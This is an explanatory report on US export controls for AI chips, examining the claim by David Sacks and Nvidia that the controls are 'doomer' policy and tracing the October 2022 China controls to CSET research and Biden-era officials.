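| Control on model weights | Gone |
| Exception for manufacturers | Still in force |
| US jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips shipped anywhere in the world | Still in force |

Under the main new control, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 750 H100s' worth) to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Existing operators above that limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted systems that recommend products or posts to users. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the roughly 40 countries that already needed licences, with an exception for American companies there. Carnegie had warned in 2025 that smuggling might move to other parts of Asia or to Latin America.

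The new rule is only partly a successor to the Diffusion Rule, although Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) treats it as one. Both apply worldwide, but the Diffusion Rule limited how much computing power a neutral country could acquire, while the new rule mostly concerns whether Chinese companies use that power. The Warsaw company that wanted 60,000 chips could now import them without a licence, as long as it did not rent too much of their capacity to Chinese customers.

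It is less clear whether BIS can regulate rented computing at all. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations and had lobbied for a bill to give it that authority, as WilmerHale pointed out. It now maintains that its October 2023 rule already barred exporters from supplying chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to the National Law Review. If that is correct, operators across Southeast Asia have been breaking the law for three years; otherwise, Chinese companies were legally renting chips they could not buy.

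## Who calls the controls doomer policy, and what is their argument?

The charge that the controls are doomer policy came from David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and from Nvidia. Sacks set it out in full two weeks after BIS announced the rescission of the Diffusion Rule, in an announcement that did not mention doomers. Nvidia took up the charge in September 2025. Its January 2025 statement had focused on red tape, secrecy and competitiveness, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company had lobbied against the rule along with Microsoft and Oracle.

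### Sacks on All-In

Sacks is a venture capitalist who hosts the business and politics podcast All-In with three other investors. He gave the fullest version of his argument in the 31 May 2025 episode, *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*. The hosts were talking about Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei had warned that AI would soon eliminate many office jobs, starting with entry-level ones. Sacks agreed that AI carried real risks, including a superintelligence beyond human control, but he thought Anthropic and its allies were exaggerating those risks in pursuit of "global AI governance".

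Sacks said that a quick search on "global compute governance" would show that its advocates wanted governments to regulate computing resources, including access to GPUs. They also wanted safety and security regulation, international agreements, and ethical and social considerations in policy. He said this sounded a lot like what the Biden administration had been doing. His examples were the Diffusion Rule, which he called a "global licensing framework to sell GPUs all over the world", Biden's executive order on AI, the AI Safety Institute (a government body that studied the risks of advanced models) and a series of international AI summits.

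Sacks then described effective altruism, the Biden administration and Anthropic as three nodes in "a very tightly wound network". He said two Biden officials had gone to work for Anthropic: Tarun Chhabra, whom he considered probably the most powerful Biden staffer on AI, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute. Dustin Moskovitz had funded a long list of AI safety groups through Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who had set up that foundation for Moskovitz, was married to Amodei's sister, a co-founder of Anthropic.

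Sacks also pointed to the Gulf states, with which the Trump administration had just begun AI partnerships. He said the Biden administration had been "pushing them into the arms of China" by refusing them chips and data centres. He found it bizarre that the former Biden officials who wrote that policy were presenting themselves as China hawks, since a hawk would want the Gulf on the American side. He concluded that they had "a desire to lock down compute" because they feared the spread of AI itself, and had switched to hawkish language because Trump's officials would not listen to the older arguments. He called this "a convenient rebranding" and wanted Republicans to know where the ideology came from and who was funding it.

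Sacks also put the chance that China would win the AI race at perhaps 30 per cent, and thought an existential catastrophe was much less likely. He argued that a country that held back its own developers to rule out every possibility of catastrophe would probably lose to China, which would not follow the same rules.

Sacks was arguing against the worldwide rule. In June 2025 he said that "the leading American semiconductor should not go to China", according to Tom's Hardware, and warned that Huawei would end up everywhere if Washington restricted sales to the rest of the world too tightly. His wording left room for selling weaker chips to China. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of Sacks, later described him as instrumental in the deal that allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell AI chips there. In May 2025 he also had a policy of his own to defend, because former Biden officials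 were criticizing the Gulf partnerships, the administration's alternative to the Diffusion Rule.

### Nvidia's "doomer science fiction"

Nvidia began using the word "doomer" when the Senate took up the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chipmakers offer advanced AI processors to American buyers before exporting them. On 4 September 2025 a company spokesperson told the reporter who wrote Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) that the Diffusion Rule defeated its own purpose and rested on "doomer science fiction", and argued against bringing it back. The three-sentence comment did not identify which part of the rule rested on science fiction. It ended by accusing "pundits feeding fake news to Congress" of trying to overturn Trump's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy.

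Nvidia applied the label to the worldwide rule in order to stop a different measure. The comparison had some basis, because the bill would also have required licences for exports to every country, including allies, and would have banned exports of the most powerful chips. But its supporters gave different reasons, saying that chips were scarce and that American firms and universities should get them first. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, called it an "America First amendment". According to the New York Times article *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*, Nvidia's lobbying presented these proposals as "a product of left-wing paranoia", which shocked the Republicans who supported them.

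Nvidia had a lot of money at stake. The New York Times put its potential AI chip sales to China at up to $50 billion over the following year. Fortune had reported in January that the company earned more than half its revenue outside the United States, including 17 per cent from China, so a worldwide licensing system would have affected most of its sales.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In autumn 2025 the argument shifted from chips to Anthropic. Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Regulatory capture means companies bend regulation to their advantage, usually at the expense of smaller rivals. The dispute then was over state laws. Anthropic had opposed a proposed ten-year federal block on state AI regulation, and it was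 the only major AI developer to support SB 53, a California law that requires more transparency from leading labs.

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, shared one of Sacks's posts and accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to impose AI laws on the whole country through California. He also said the EA and AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and was angry about losing influence. Krishnan co-wrote the AI Action Plan, so he was defending his own work. His complaint was about the regulation of AI models, so it isn't evidence of what he thought about the origin of the chip controls.

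Amodei replied in a statement to "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's positions and said he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance that policy should maximize uses of AI that help people and minimize harmful ones. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys".

Sacks repeated the capture charge in an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025). The firm promised listeners that the conversation would expose the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies. The hosts had their own interest, since the firm invests in start-ups that would have to comply with new AI rules.

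A week later Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the American public's distrust of AI. He cited polling in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent of Americans, and attributed the gap to "propaganda money" from effective altruists (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). This was a claim about public opinion, not about chips. It is also weak. If donors who fear extinction had manufactured the distrust, one would expect extinction to rank higher among people's worries, but Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs instead. Sacks also has a business interest in light regulation of technology through his venture firm, Craft Ventures, though it is less clear how much the firm stood to gain from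 chip exports.

On All-In on 27 March 2026, Sacks again objected to worldwide chip licensing, this time together with licensing of AI models. By then he had left his post as AI adviser and become co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign site, quoted him as saying that Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", under which companies would have to ask the government before they released a new model or sold GPUs "anywhere in the world". Sacks said Anthropic's reasons might be ideological, but that such a system would in any case benefit big companies and create "moats" that new entrants could not cross.

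### Huang's "science fiction"

Jensen Huang has used similar vocabulary, but mostly not about export controls. In early 2026 he told the podcast No Priors that "very well-respected people" had done damage by painting a "doomer narrative", an end-of-the-world narrative and a "science fiction narrative". He asked what purpose executives and scientists had in taking such stories to the government. Tom's Guide's *'People have painted a doomer narrative'*, which was mostly about warnings of unemployment, gave chip export controls as one example of the regulation he opposed, but that was the reporter's paraphrase, not a quotation from Huang.

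His July 2026 interview is even harder to read as a comment on chip controls. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, he called predictions that AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense". He urged officials not to make policy from "science fiction", and said that some companies, which he didn't name, hoped for regulations "to their advantage". The policy questions in the background were how to manage the most advanced AI systems and whether to restrict open models from China.

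Huang generally makes a commercial and strategic argument for selling chips to China. In May 2026 he said that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. In remarks prepared for Congress on 1 December, he compared chip restrictions to the American failure in 5G telecoms equipment, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*. He also accepted that "national security must set the boundaries" of exports. Neither article reports him calling the China controls doomer policy. He usually keeps his "science fiction" remarks separate from his argument about China, so citing them as an attack on the chip rules conflates the two.

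Huang's company, Nvidia, gains both from exports and from any rise in AI use, because customers who use more AI need more chips. Fear that slows adoption at home would hurt the company even if every export control disappeared. In an opening statement at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested that Huang's political donations, which she said included a million dollars for Trump's inauguration, might explain why the administration had not stopped chips from reaching China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her claim about the donations is an allegation, but nobody disputes that Nvidia wants the sales.

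### The likeness to compute governance

These statements contain five claims, which would prove quite different things even if all were true: that the controls resemble the aims of compute governance, that people who worked on AI for Biden went on to Anthropic, that one donor pays for much of the AI safety movement, that the controls favour large firms, and that the controls rest on speculative fears.

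Sacks was right that the Diffusion Rule did what some advocates of compute governance want. It regulated access to GPUs almost everywhere, and BIS hoped that it would give officials time to understand each generation of models. The advocates therefore had reason to welcome the rule, but this does not show that they produced it, because people with different fears can want the same policy. The aims Sacks listed were also very general. Any government interested in AI will probably pass some safety rules, sign some international agreements and talk about ethics. Only one of the four Biden policies he listed was about chips, and he did not include the October 2022 controls, which came before all four.

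The Trump administration's own remote-access rule of November 2026 also applies worldwide. Chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorization if the operator later rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters must also keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. Neil Shah, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, said, "The US has moved from export controls to global compute governance" (quoted from ABC News in the German article *Chip-Exportkontrollen*, 2026). Sacks had criticized Biden's policy in almost the same words. Yet few people would infer from the new rule that effective altruists had captured Trump's Commerce Department, which issued it.

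Sacks could fairly answer that the new rule targets Chinese users, while the Diffusion Rule also capped neutral countries. The question is then again about the Gulf, and whether he is right to infer that nobody who cared mainly about China would have written the caps.

The inference assumes that all China hawks want the same policy. Some want to sell chips to the Gulf so that it builds on American technology. Others want limits because they fear that chips sold there will end up in Chinese hands, or that the world's largest clusters will sit in countries on good terms with Beijing. BIS gave diversion as a reason for the rule. Sacks had a case that the caps were bad strategy, but not a good case that the people who wrote them were only pretending to be China hawks.

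His claim about rebranding can be tested. If former Biden officials took up the China argument to suit Trump, they should have defended chip controls mainly on grounds of AI risk before the November 2024 election and talked about China afterwards. BIS's published reasons for the 2022 and 2023 controls already cited Chinese weapons and military intelligence, which is evidence against his claim. But those rules were only about China, and officials may have had motives they didn't publish. What they wrote before joining the government would be better evidence. Without such a test, the accusation is nearly impossible to answer, because any hawkish statement the officials make counts as more rebranding.

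### Staff and donors

The two officials Sacks named did move to Anthropic. Ben Buchanan, whom Anthropic had also engaged, would have been a stronger example than either. He advised the Biden White House on AI and had a much more direct part in the Diffusion Rule than Kelly, whose institute did not issue export licences. People tend to join organisations whose aims they share, so the moves are some evidence that these officials already had an outlook close to Anthropic's while in government.

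These hires are limited evidence, though, since the officials took the jobs after the policies were in place. Anthropic had ordinary reasons to hire people who understood Washington and national security, and it employed Republican-aligned policy staff too. To show that the company or its ideas shaped the rule, one would need to know what the officials believed when they worked on it, or whether Anthropic influenced the drafting.

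Anthropic's outlook also does not quite fit Sacks's account. Nolan reported that Amodei urged stricter export controls on China to protect American national security. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that refusing to sell chips to China was the right strategy because sales would boost the Chinese chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Huang predicts instead that a ban on sales will drive China to build up its own industry. The two men disagree about how Chinese industry responds to American chips, and neither position requires a view on extinction. Amodei is not neutral, since his company competes with Chinese developers.

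The claim about money draws on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology and culture, who has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict AI regulation or a halt to advanced development. She traces much of their funding to a few donors: Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest funder. On All-In, Sacks read out her complaint that many of the groups had the same people, the same funder and nearly the same names.

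If that is right, a count of organisations overstates how many independent people hold the view. When ten think tanks with one funder endorse a chip cap, their endorsements should not count as ten separate judgements. But shared funding does not weaken the arguments themselves. Adelstein told Roytburg that some wealthy people's belief in a serious risk "isn't an argument against it".

The large sums cited are not a reliable measure of spending on campaigning. Jason Calacanis, one of Sacks's co-hosts, spoke of $1.6 billion for groups that scare people and make online videos. Roytburg, citing Weiss-Blatt, described more than $1 billion for efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk, which would include a good deal of research as well as campaigning. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also carried unprecedented risks, a view "shared by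 leaders across the political spectrum". It said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing those risks. This fairly describes its stated aims but does not answer the complaint that funding is concentrated, since nonpartisan groups can still depend on a single funder.

For the chip controls, the money matters only if it reached the people who wrote them. Anthropic is an unlikely route. CSET, a Georgetown research centre founded mostly with Open Philanthropy money, is a more plausible one because its staff worked on technology and national security before the controls existed.

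Sacks also emphasized Moskovitz's politics, pointing to his support for Chesa Boudin, the San Francisco district attorney whom voters recalled. This was probably effective with Republicans, but a donor's views on criminal justice are irrelevant to whether Poland should be able to buy 60,000 GPUs.

### Who gains from the controls

Unlike the rest of the argument, Sacks's charge of regulatory capture does not depend on anyone fearing AI, because a company could want rules that keep out competitors without believing any of the warnings about catastrophe. On All-In in May 2025, another host, Chamath Palihapitiya, suggested that Anthropic's warnings coincided with its fundraising. Sacks disagreed, saying "I think they believe it all the time". By March 2026 he was arguing that the motive made no difference because the effect would be the same.

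That is the most defensible form of the charge, and it makes the "doomer" label irrelevant. If true, it would show that the policy harms competition, which is a good reason to oppose or amend it, but it would not show who wrote the policy. If the real motive was profit, the people behind the policy were not doomers.

The charge of favouring large firms fits a licensing system for models better than it fits the chip rule. Having to ask permission before releasing a model would burden a small developer proportionately much more than a large one. The Diffusion Rule set no limit on what an American start-up could buy for use at home, and it exempted small orders abroad. It did favour large American cloud companies over Polish or Indian ones, but it also limited where the American companies could put their computing power, and Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against it.

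Anthropic was among the AI companies that publicly backed the Diffusion Rule, so Sacks had grounds for saying that it wanted licensing for chips as well as models. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the rule, since controls that hold back its Chinese competitors may leave more chips for American buyers. That interest is similar in kind to Nvidia's interest in selling the chips.

On All-In, Sacks also claimed that before Trump's election the Biden administration was about to "anoint" two or three AI companies in return for left-wing values in their models. He cited the executive order and some politically slanted AI outputs as evidence, but neither comes close to showing such a bargain, and the chip controls contain nothing like it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has made a similar claim about a plan to block start-ups.

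### Speculative fears

The claim that the controls rest on speculative fears bears most directly on whether they were good policy, because a rule that made sense only if runaway AI was near would be bad policy if it was not.

Nvidia and Sacks meant different things by the claim. Nvidia called the basis of the rule science fiction, whereas Sacks accepted that a superintelligence might escape human control and said that he thought about it "all the time". He objected to policies that gave this risk too much weight compared with a Chinese victory. His argument also works better against strict safety requirements for American developers than against export controls. Such requirements could slow American developers down while Chinese developers carried on, but an export control mainly burdens foreign buyers and the companies that sell to them. Sacks therefore needed a further premise to argue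 that export controls help China take the lead. He said that the country with "the biggest ecosystem" would win and that American policy should therefore spread American chips.

The word "doomer" makes it hard to tell which fear a speaker is rejecting. In 25 minutes on All-In, the hosts discussed mass unemployment, bioweapons, superintelligence and diversity requirements as parts of a single campaign. These issues have different advocates and lead to different policies. A person who worries about truck drivers' jobs has no particular reason to cap chip exports to Brazil, and a rule about diversity in AI outputs would not prevent people from losing control of AI.

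Sacks came closest to attacking one of BIS's actual reasons when he discussed bioweapons. He said that Anthropic had once demonstrated a model helping a would-be bioterrorist, and that the demonstration had alarmed the British government but was later "discredited". He gave no details, and he allowed that somebody might one day misuse AI to make a bioweapon. BIS listed help with biological and chemical weapons among the dangers, so if Sacks was right that people had exaggerated that danger, the case for the Diffusion Rule was weaker than its preamble suggests. BIS's concerns about the Chinese military, cyber attacks and smuggling would remain.

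## Where did the October 2022 controls on China come from?

Several of the officials who built the October 2022 controls had published papers about chips and China before they joined the Biden administration. Those papers are a fair test of David Sacks's suspicion that such people adopted hawkish language only because Trump's officials wouldn't listen to anything else. They also let readers compare what these officials proposed, while Open Philanthropy was paying for their research, with what BIS did a few years later.

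Two magazines have reconstructed what happened inside the government in between. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* draws on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden administration and both Trump administrations. Many of them spoke anonymously, and people who design a policy care how it looks afterwards, so the two accounts are probably more reliable on the order of events than on motives.

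### Huawei, SMIC and ASML

In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that nobody may supply with American technology without a licence. Officials accused Huawei of breaking US sanctions on Iran. According to WIRED, experts thought officials also wanted to weaken a company whose 5G networks might help Chinese spies. The listing hurt Huawei much less than officials had predicted. Export law at the time covered goods leaving the United States, but factories in Taiwan and elsewhere made many of the chips that American companies designed. The economist Bown (2021) explained in *The Missing Chips* that the 2019 measure did not cover those chips.

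Commerce closed the gap in 2020 by writing a version of the foreign direct product rule just for Huawei. Any chip factory in the world that used American equipment or software now needed a licence to supply Huawei, and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that leads the industry, complied. Kevin Wolf, an export control official under Obama, told WIRED that everybody expected this "very novel extraterritorial control" to stop with Huawei. But the Biden administration applied it to Russia in February 2022 and to China that October.

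The first Trump administration also put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List, and pressed the Dutch government to limit what ASML could sell to China. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. In 2019 the Dutch decided not to renew its licence to ship them to Chinese customers. Without EUV, Chinese factories would find it very hard to get past the "7 nanometre" generation of chips, which was already one behind the best. (Chipmakers name each generation after a length in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean denser and more efficient chips.)

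Long before the October 2022 controls, American regulators had a practice of keeping China's chip industry two generations behind, according to *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, a Reuters report in The Financial Express.

WIRED's reporters thought that ordinary worries about the Chinese military, human rights and unfair trade were enough to explain these measures, without any particular view of AI. The Trump administration's first control on AI itself was a January 2020 licence requirement for a kind of satellite imagery software (Bown 2020). By the time Trump left office, the US government had a legal tool that reached foreign factories, and the Dutch were refusing to sell China the best chipmaking machines. But US chip measures mostly targeted named Chinese companies, and Nvidia could still sell its most powerful processors to nearly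 anyone else in China.

### What CSET recommended

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress told the Commerce Department to consider controls on emerging technologies. That November, BIS asked for public comments. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, replied on 10 January 2019. Matheny (2019) advised against most controls on AI software, which is easy to copy and hard to define. He also advised against controls on AI chips, which he called "not currently desirable points of export control".

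His main reason was import substitution, meaning that a country cut off from foreign chips will learn to make its own. The US government had stopped Intel from supplying processors for the Chinese supercomputer TaihuLight. China used a processor of its own design instead, and TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world for two years. By Matheny's account, Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars, while Chinese processor makers gained as much and a good deal of experience. Jensen Huang makes nearly the same argument today.

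Matheny wanted to control the machines that make chips. Firms in a few democratic countries produced almost all of them. American companies made 47 per cent, Japanese companies 30 per cent and Dutch companies about 17 per cent. A single set of the latest lithography equipment cost $120 million and was too big and fragile to smuggle. Existing controls on such equipment had not led China to produce its own.

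According to CSIS, one of the companies barred from buying Intel's chips obtained them anyway through shell companies. That is a reason to apply controls to a whole country, so Matheny's conclusion from the episode, that chips should not be controlled, is debatable.

CSET's later papers kept to his position and filled in the details. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that AI chips were "not yet a promising target for expanded regulation". Flynn thought the order of the restrictions was decisive. If the United States restricted chips first, China would buy chipmaking machines and build factories. If it restricted the machines first, China would have to keep buying foreign chips, and the United States could then block sales to particular customers, such as the Chinese army, without creating a Chinese rival to Nvidia.

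In the same month Tarun Chhabra, also at CSET, co-wrote a report that assumed leading AI chips would be exported to China and urged the United States and its allies to "coordinate on the terms". Two months later a Brookings Institution paper, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020), called the Dutch decision on EUV a commendable start and proposed going much further, with the United States, Japan and the Netherlands no longer licensing lithography machines able to make chips of the 45-nanometre generation or better. The paper estimated that controls on equipment would cut China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, from 3 per cent to 0.2 per cent. It also said the allies "should export chips to China for peaceful commercial purposes", with exceptions for the military and for state surveillance.

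The longest of these papers, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021), came out in January 2021, as Biden was taking office. It set out eight groups of options and a flowchart for choosing between them. Khan recommended "presumptive denial" of licences for advanced chipmaking equipment, and observed that officials usually approved applications under the existing case-by-case policy, so the controls had little effect. He was as cautious about chips as Matheny had been, and wrote that a broad ban "could severely and irreparably harm the U.S. semiconductor industry". Chinese companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while Beijing's subsidies to its own chip industry were about $15 billion. A ban would turn a good part of that spending into a much larger subsidy for the industry.

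All of these people based their case for controls on Chinese weapons, Chinese surveillance and the advantages of keeping China dependent on democratic suppliers. Matheny sent his letter almost six years before the 2024 election, so the group did not adopt the China argument for Trump's second term. Think tanks may have tailored it to his first administration in 2019 and 2020, but the same people kept making it under a Democratic administration, which Sacks's explanation doesn't account for.

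### The National Security Commission on AI

Proposals also came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to study how AI would affect American security. Matheny was a member. The commission's interim report of November 2019, quoted by the lawyer Abdelhady, called for export controls to protect American and allied advantages in AI hardware, "in particular in semiconductor manufacturing equipment". Its final report of March 2021 recommended that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands presumptively deny export licences for machines able to make chips of the 16-nanometre generation and below, according to van Gerven's *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*. The commission also wanted the government to make the informal two-generation practice official policy.

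The commission's support gave the idea much broader backing than one Georgetown research centre could, but it wasn't an independent second opinion, since Matheny sat on the commission while running CSET. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the most influential institutions outside government on the subject. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission and later worked on export controls in the Biden administration, gave the previous administration some of the credit: "The Trump administration demonstrated we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off."

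### The proposals beside the rule

| Subject | CSET papers, 2019 to 2021 | BIS rule, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chipmaking equipment for Chinese factories | Presume denial | Presumed denial |
| AI chips for the Chinese military and for surveillance | Refuse | Presumed denial |
| AI chips for ordinary Chinese companies | Keep selling | Presumed denial |
| Chips from foreign factories | Use the foreign direct product rule if allies will not cooperate | Used it from the start |
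| Equipment controls without Japan and the Netherlands | Advised against | Acted alone, then persuaded both |
| Renting large amounts of computing power | Vet the customers | Not covered |

The rule follows the papers closely on chipmaking equipment. BIS set its threshold for logic chips, which do calculations, at the 16- and 14-nanometre generations. Khan had listed a 16-nanometre threshold among those most likely to last, and the commission had also recommended 16 nanometres.

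The rule's controls on AI chips do what CSET's papers warned against. They barred Nvidia from selling its best processors to any Chinese customer, including companies that only wanted to recommend videos or translate documents. Matheny, Flynn and Khan had all argued in print for letting such customers buy. CSET's papers were therefore not the blueprint for the chip controls, which are the part of the policy that Nvidia has fought hardest.

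The proposal in the last row took longer to become policy. Khan pointed out in 2021 that a Chinese company could get around a chip ban by renting time on the same chips from a cloud provider, and proposed that governments vet large purchases. BIS did not restrict these rentals in 2022. The Trump administration tried to do so with the remote-access rule of November 2026.

### From Georgetown to the White House

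According to both histories, work on equipment controls began during the transition, before Biden's inauguration. By the end of 2021, the people who had made the proposals were in positions to carry them out. Matheny held several senior White House posts dealing with technology and national security from March 2021 to June 2022. Khan and Chhabra worked at the National Security Council, and McGuire went to the State Department. Ben Buchanan, another CSET scholar, also joined the White House. He had written in 2020 that time to restrain China's access to computing power was running out.

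These staff members needed approval from people who had no connection with CSET. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, backed them. Former officials told The Wire China that Biden asked for controls that were narrow and "surgical", though he told his team to "go for the jugular" on competition with China in general. Biden had approved the plan by early 2022.

Alan Estevez, who would have to issue the rule as head of BIS, took up his post after that, in the spring of 2022. He had spent more than three decades at the Pentagon. He told WIRED that soon after he started, Chhabra and Matheny explained over breakfast that they were planning something big and would need his help. His own reason for going along was that military planners would rather face an opponent with worse technology, whether or not AI was about to make a great leap.

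Several former officials said Chhabra was the person who got the policy through. He had to bring together the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. One former Commerce official said Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in". Estevez recalled that he and Chhabra agreed on the direction but argued all the time about how far to go. The White House wanted to restrict more items, while Commerce, whose job includes helping American companies sell abroad, wanted a more tailored list.

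The same disagreement returned in 2023, when officials were choosing the threshold for the revised rule. Commerce, under Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia keep selling China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The White House and the three other departments rejected this, according to one person who spoke to The Wire China. By then Matheny had left to run RAND, a research organisation that often works for the government, and the Pentagon opposed the idea as firmly as anyone from CSET. Raimondo supported other tightening measures, but near the end of Biden's term she told The Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and described the controls as speed bumps.

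Several pressures set the date of the rule. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands were going slowly. In August 2022 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China fired missiles into the waters around it. A former official said this had created an "enabling environment" for the controls, though they were not a response to it. Also in August, the administration privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. The full rule followed on 7 October, and in January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to follow.

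### Why officials went further than the papers

In 2021, according to WIRED, an unnamed White House official decided that it was no longer enough to deny China the machines for making advanced chips while still selling it the chips. Researchers had begun to debate how capable large language models might become if developers trained them on ever more chips. Nobody knew the answer, so some officials were no longer willing to let China buy the best chips.

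This is the best evidence for Sacks's account, because it means a changed view of AI helped turn a policy on machines into a ban on chips. Some former officials told WIRED that artificial general intelligence, an AI better than people at every kind of intellectual work, was explicitly on their minds. Some thought a country with a strong AI system could use it to build stronger ones, and that its rivals might never catch up. Officials who found these ideas absurd would have had less reason to go beyond the CSET proposals.

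Other officials worried about particular AI abilities, such as automated hacking, propaganda or help with biological weapons. Still others said that AI was hardly involved, and pointed to reports that a Chinese company may have used American software to design chips for a supercomputer on which the Chinese military developed hypersonic missiles. Their account fits the justification BIS published, which was about weapons and surveillance. Nobody has shown which of these motives mattered most, and officials describing their motives three years later, after ChatGPT had drawn public attention to the technology, may have overstated AI's role.

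Even the officials who were thinking about general intelligence told WIRED that they feared China would develop it first. Fear of losing control of such a system is a different concern, and it would justify slowing down American developers as much as Chinese ones.

Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan and quit the government in August 2025, rejected both versions. He called the military rationale "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and said the controls were really about economic competition, since the Chinese army would get whatever chips it needed. He may be right about the effect of the controls, but the officials turned down a simpler commercial option, which was to let Nvidia earn the money from chip sales to China.

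Khan's position changed along with the policy. In 2021 he feared that a broad ban might cripple the American industry. In 2025, when Trump was considering letting Nvidia sell China a weakened version of its next chip, Khan told The Wire China that unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy". In print, at least, his earlier opposition to a ban had always depended on what China could make for itself, so he could say that the 2022 equipment controls had met his condition. Flynn, who had said "not yet", could give the same answer.

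### The money and the hiring documents

Open Philanthropy started CSET with a $55 million grant. It gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021 and provided nearly all of its funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny, Khan, Chhabra and Buchanan all worked at CSET on the same set of questions before becoming White House officials.

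The newspaper, which is conservative, obtained documents about one of the four, Buchanan, under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the documents, Matheny hired him from CSET to help with AI policy, using the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities and think tanks lend staff to the government. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he was in the White House, and the government reimbursed the university each month. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

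The Examiner also connected the hiring with Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was a major investor in the company's first funding round in early 2021, at about the time that Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. The dates weaken this as an explanation of the 2022 rule, since Matheny had recommended equipment controls to Commerce two years before Moskovitz invested. The newspaper also reported that the Trump administration had "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports", but that was the Diffusion Rule, and the October 2022 controls on China stayed in force.

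Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had raised the hiring question in 2024 in a series of letters to federal agencies. He wrote that there were "reasonable concerns" that fellows on loan were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders, and he named Moskovitz. He also accused large AI companies of using the arrangement to pursue an "anti-competitive agenda" from inside the government.

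Cruz's narrower worry deserves more attention than his accusation about companies. A foundation that pays for nearly all the research on a question, and then sees the researchers move into government together, has had a large influence on policy even if it never gives an instruction. Many of the officials who read CSET's papers in 2021 had written them. But neither the Examiner nor either magazine reported that Open Philanthropy or Moskovitz told anyone what to recommend, and the Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. If the foundation wanted CSET to campaign for a ban on selling AI chips to China, it failed, because CSET's papers argued against one for two years.

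### The same charge from the left

The socialist magazine Jacobin blamed the chip controls on people who fear AI catastrophe before Republicans did. Its May 2023 article *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, by Jacob Davis, described longtermists as "key players" in the October 2022 decision, which many commentators had attributed to protectionists and ordinary opponents of China. Longtermists believe that protecting the very long-term future of humanity should be a leading moral priority, and many effective altruists who work on AI share this view.

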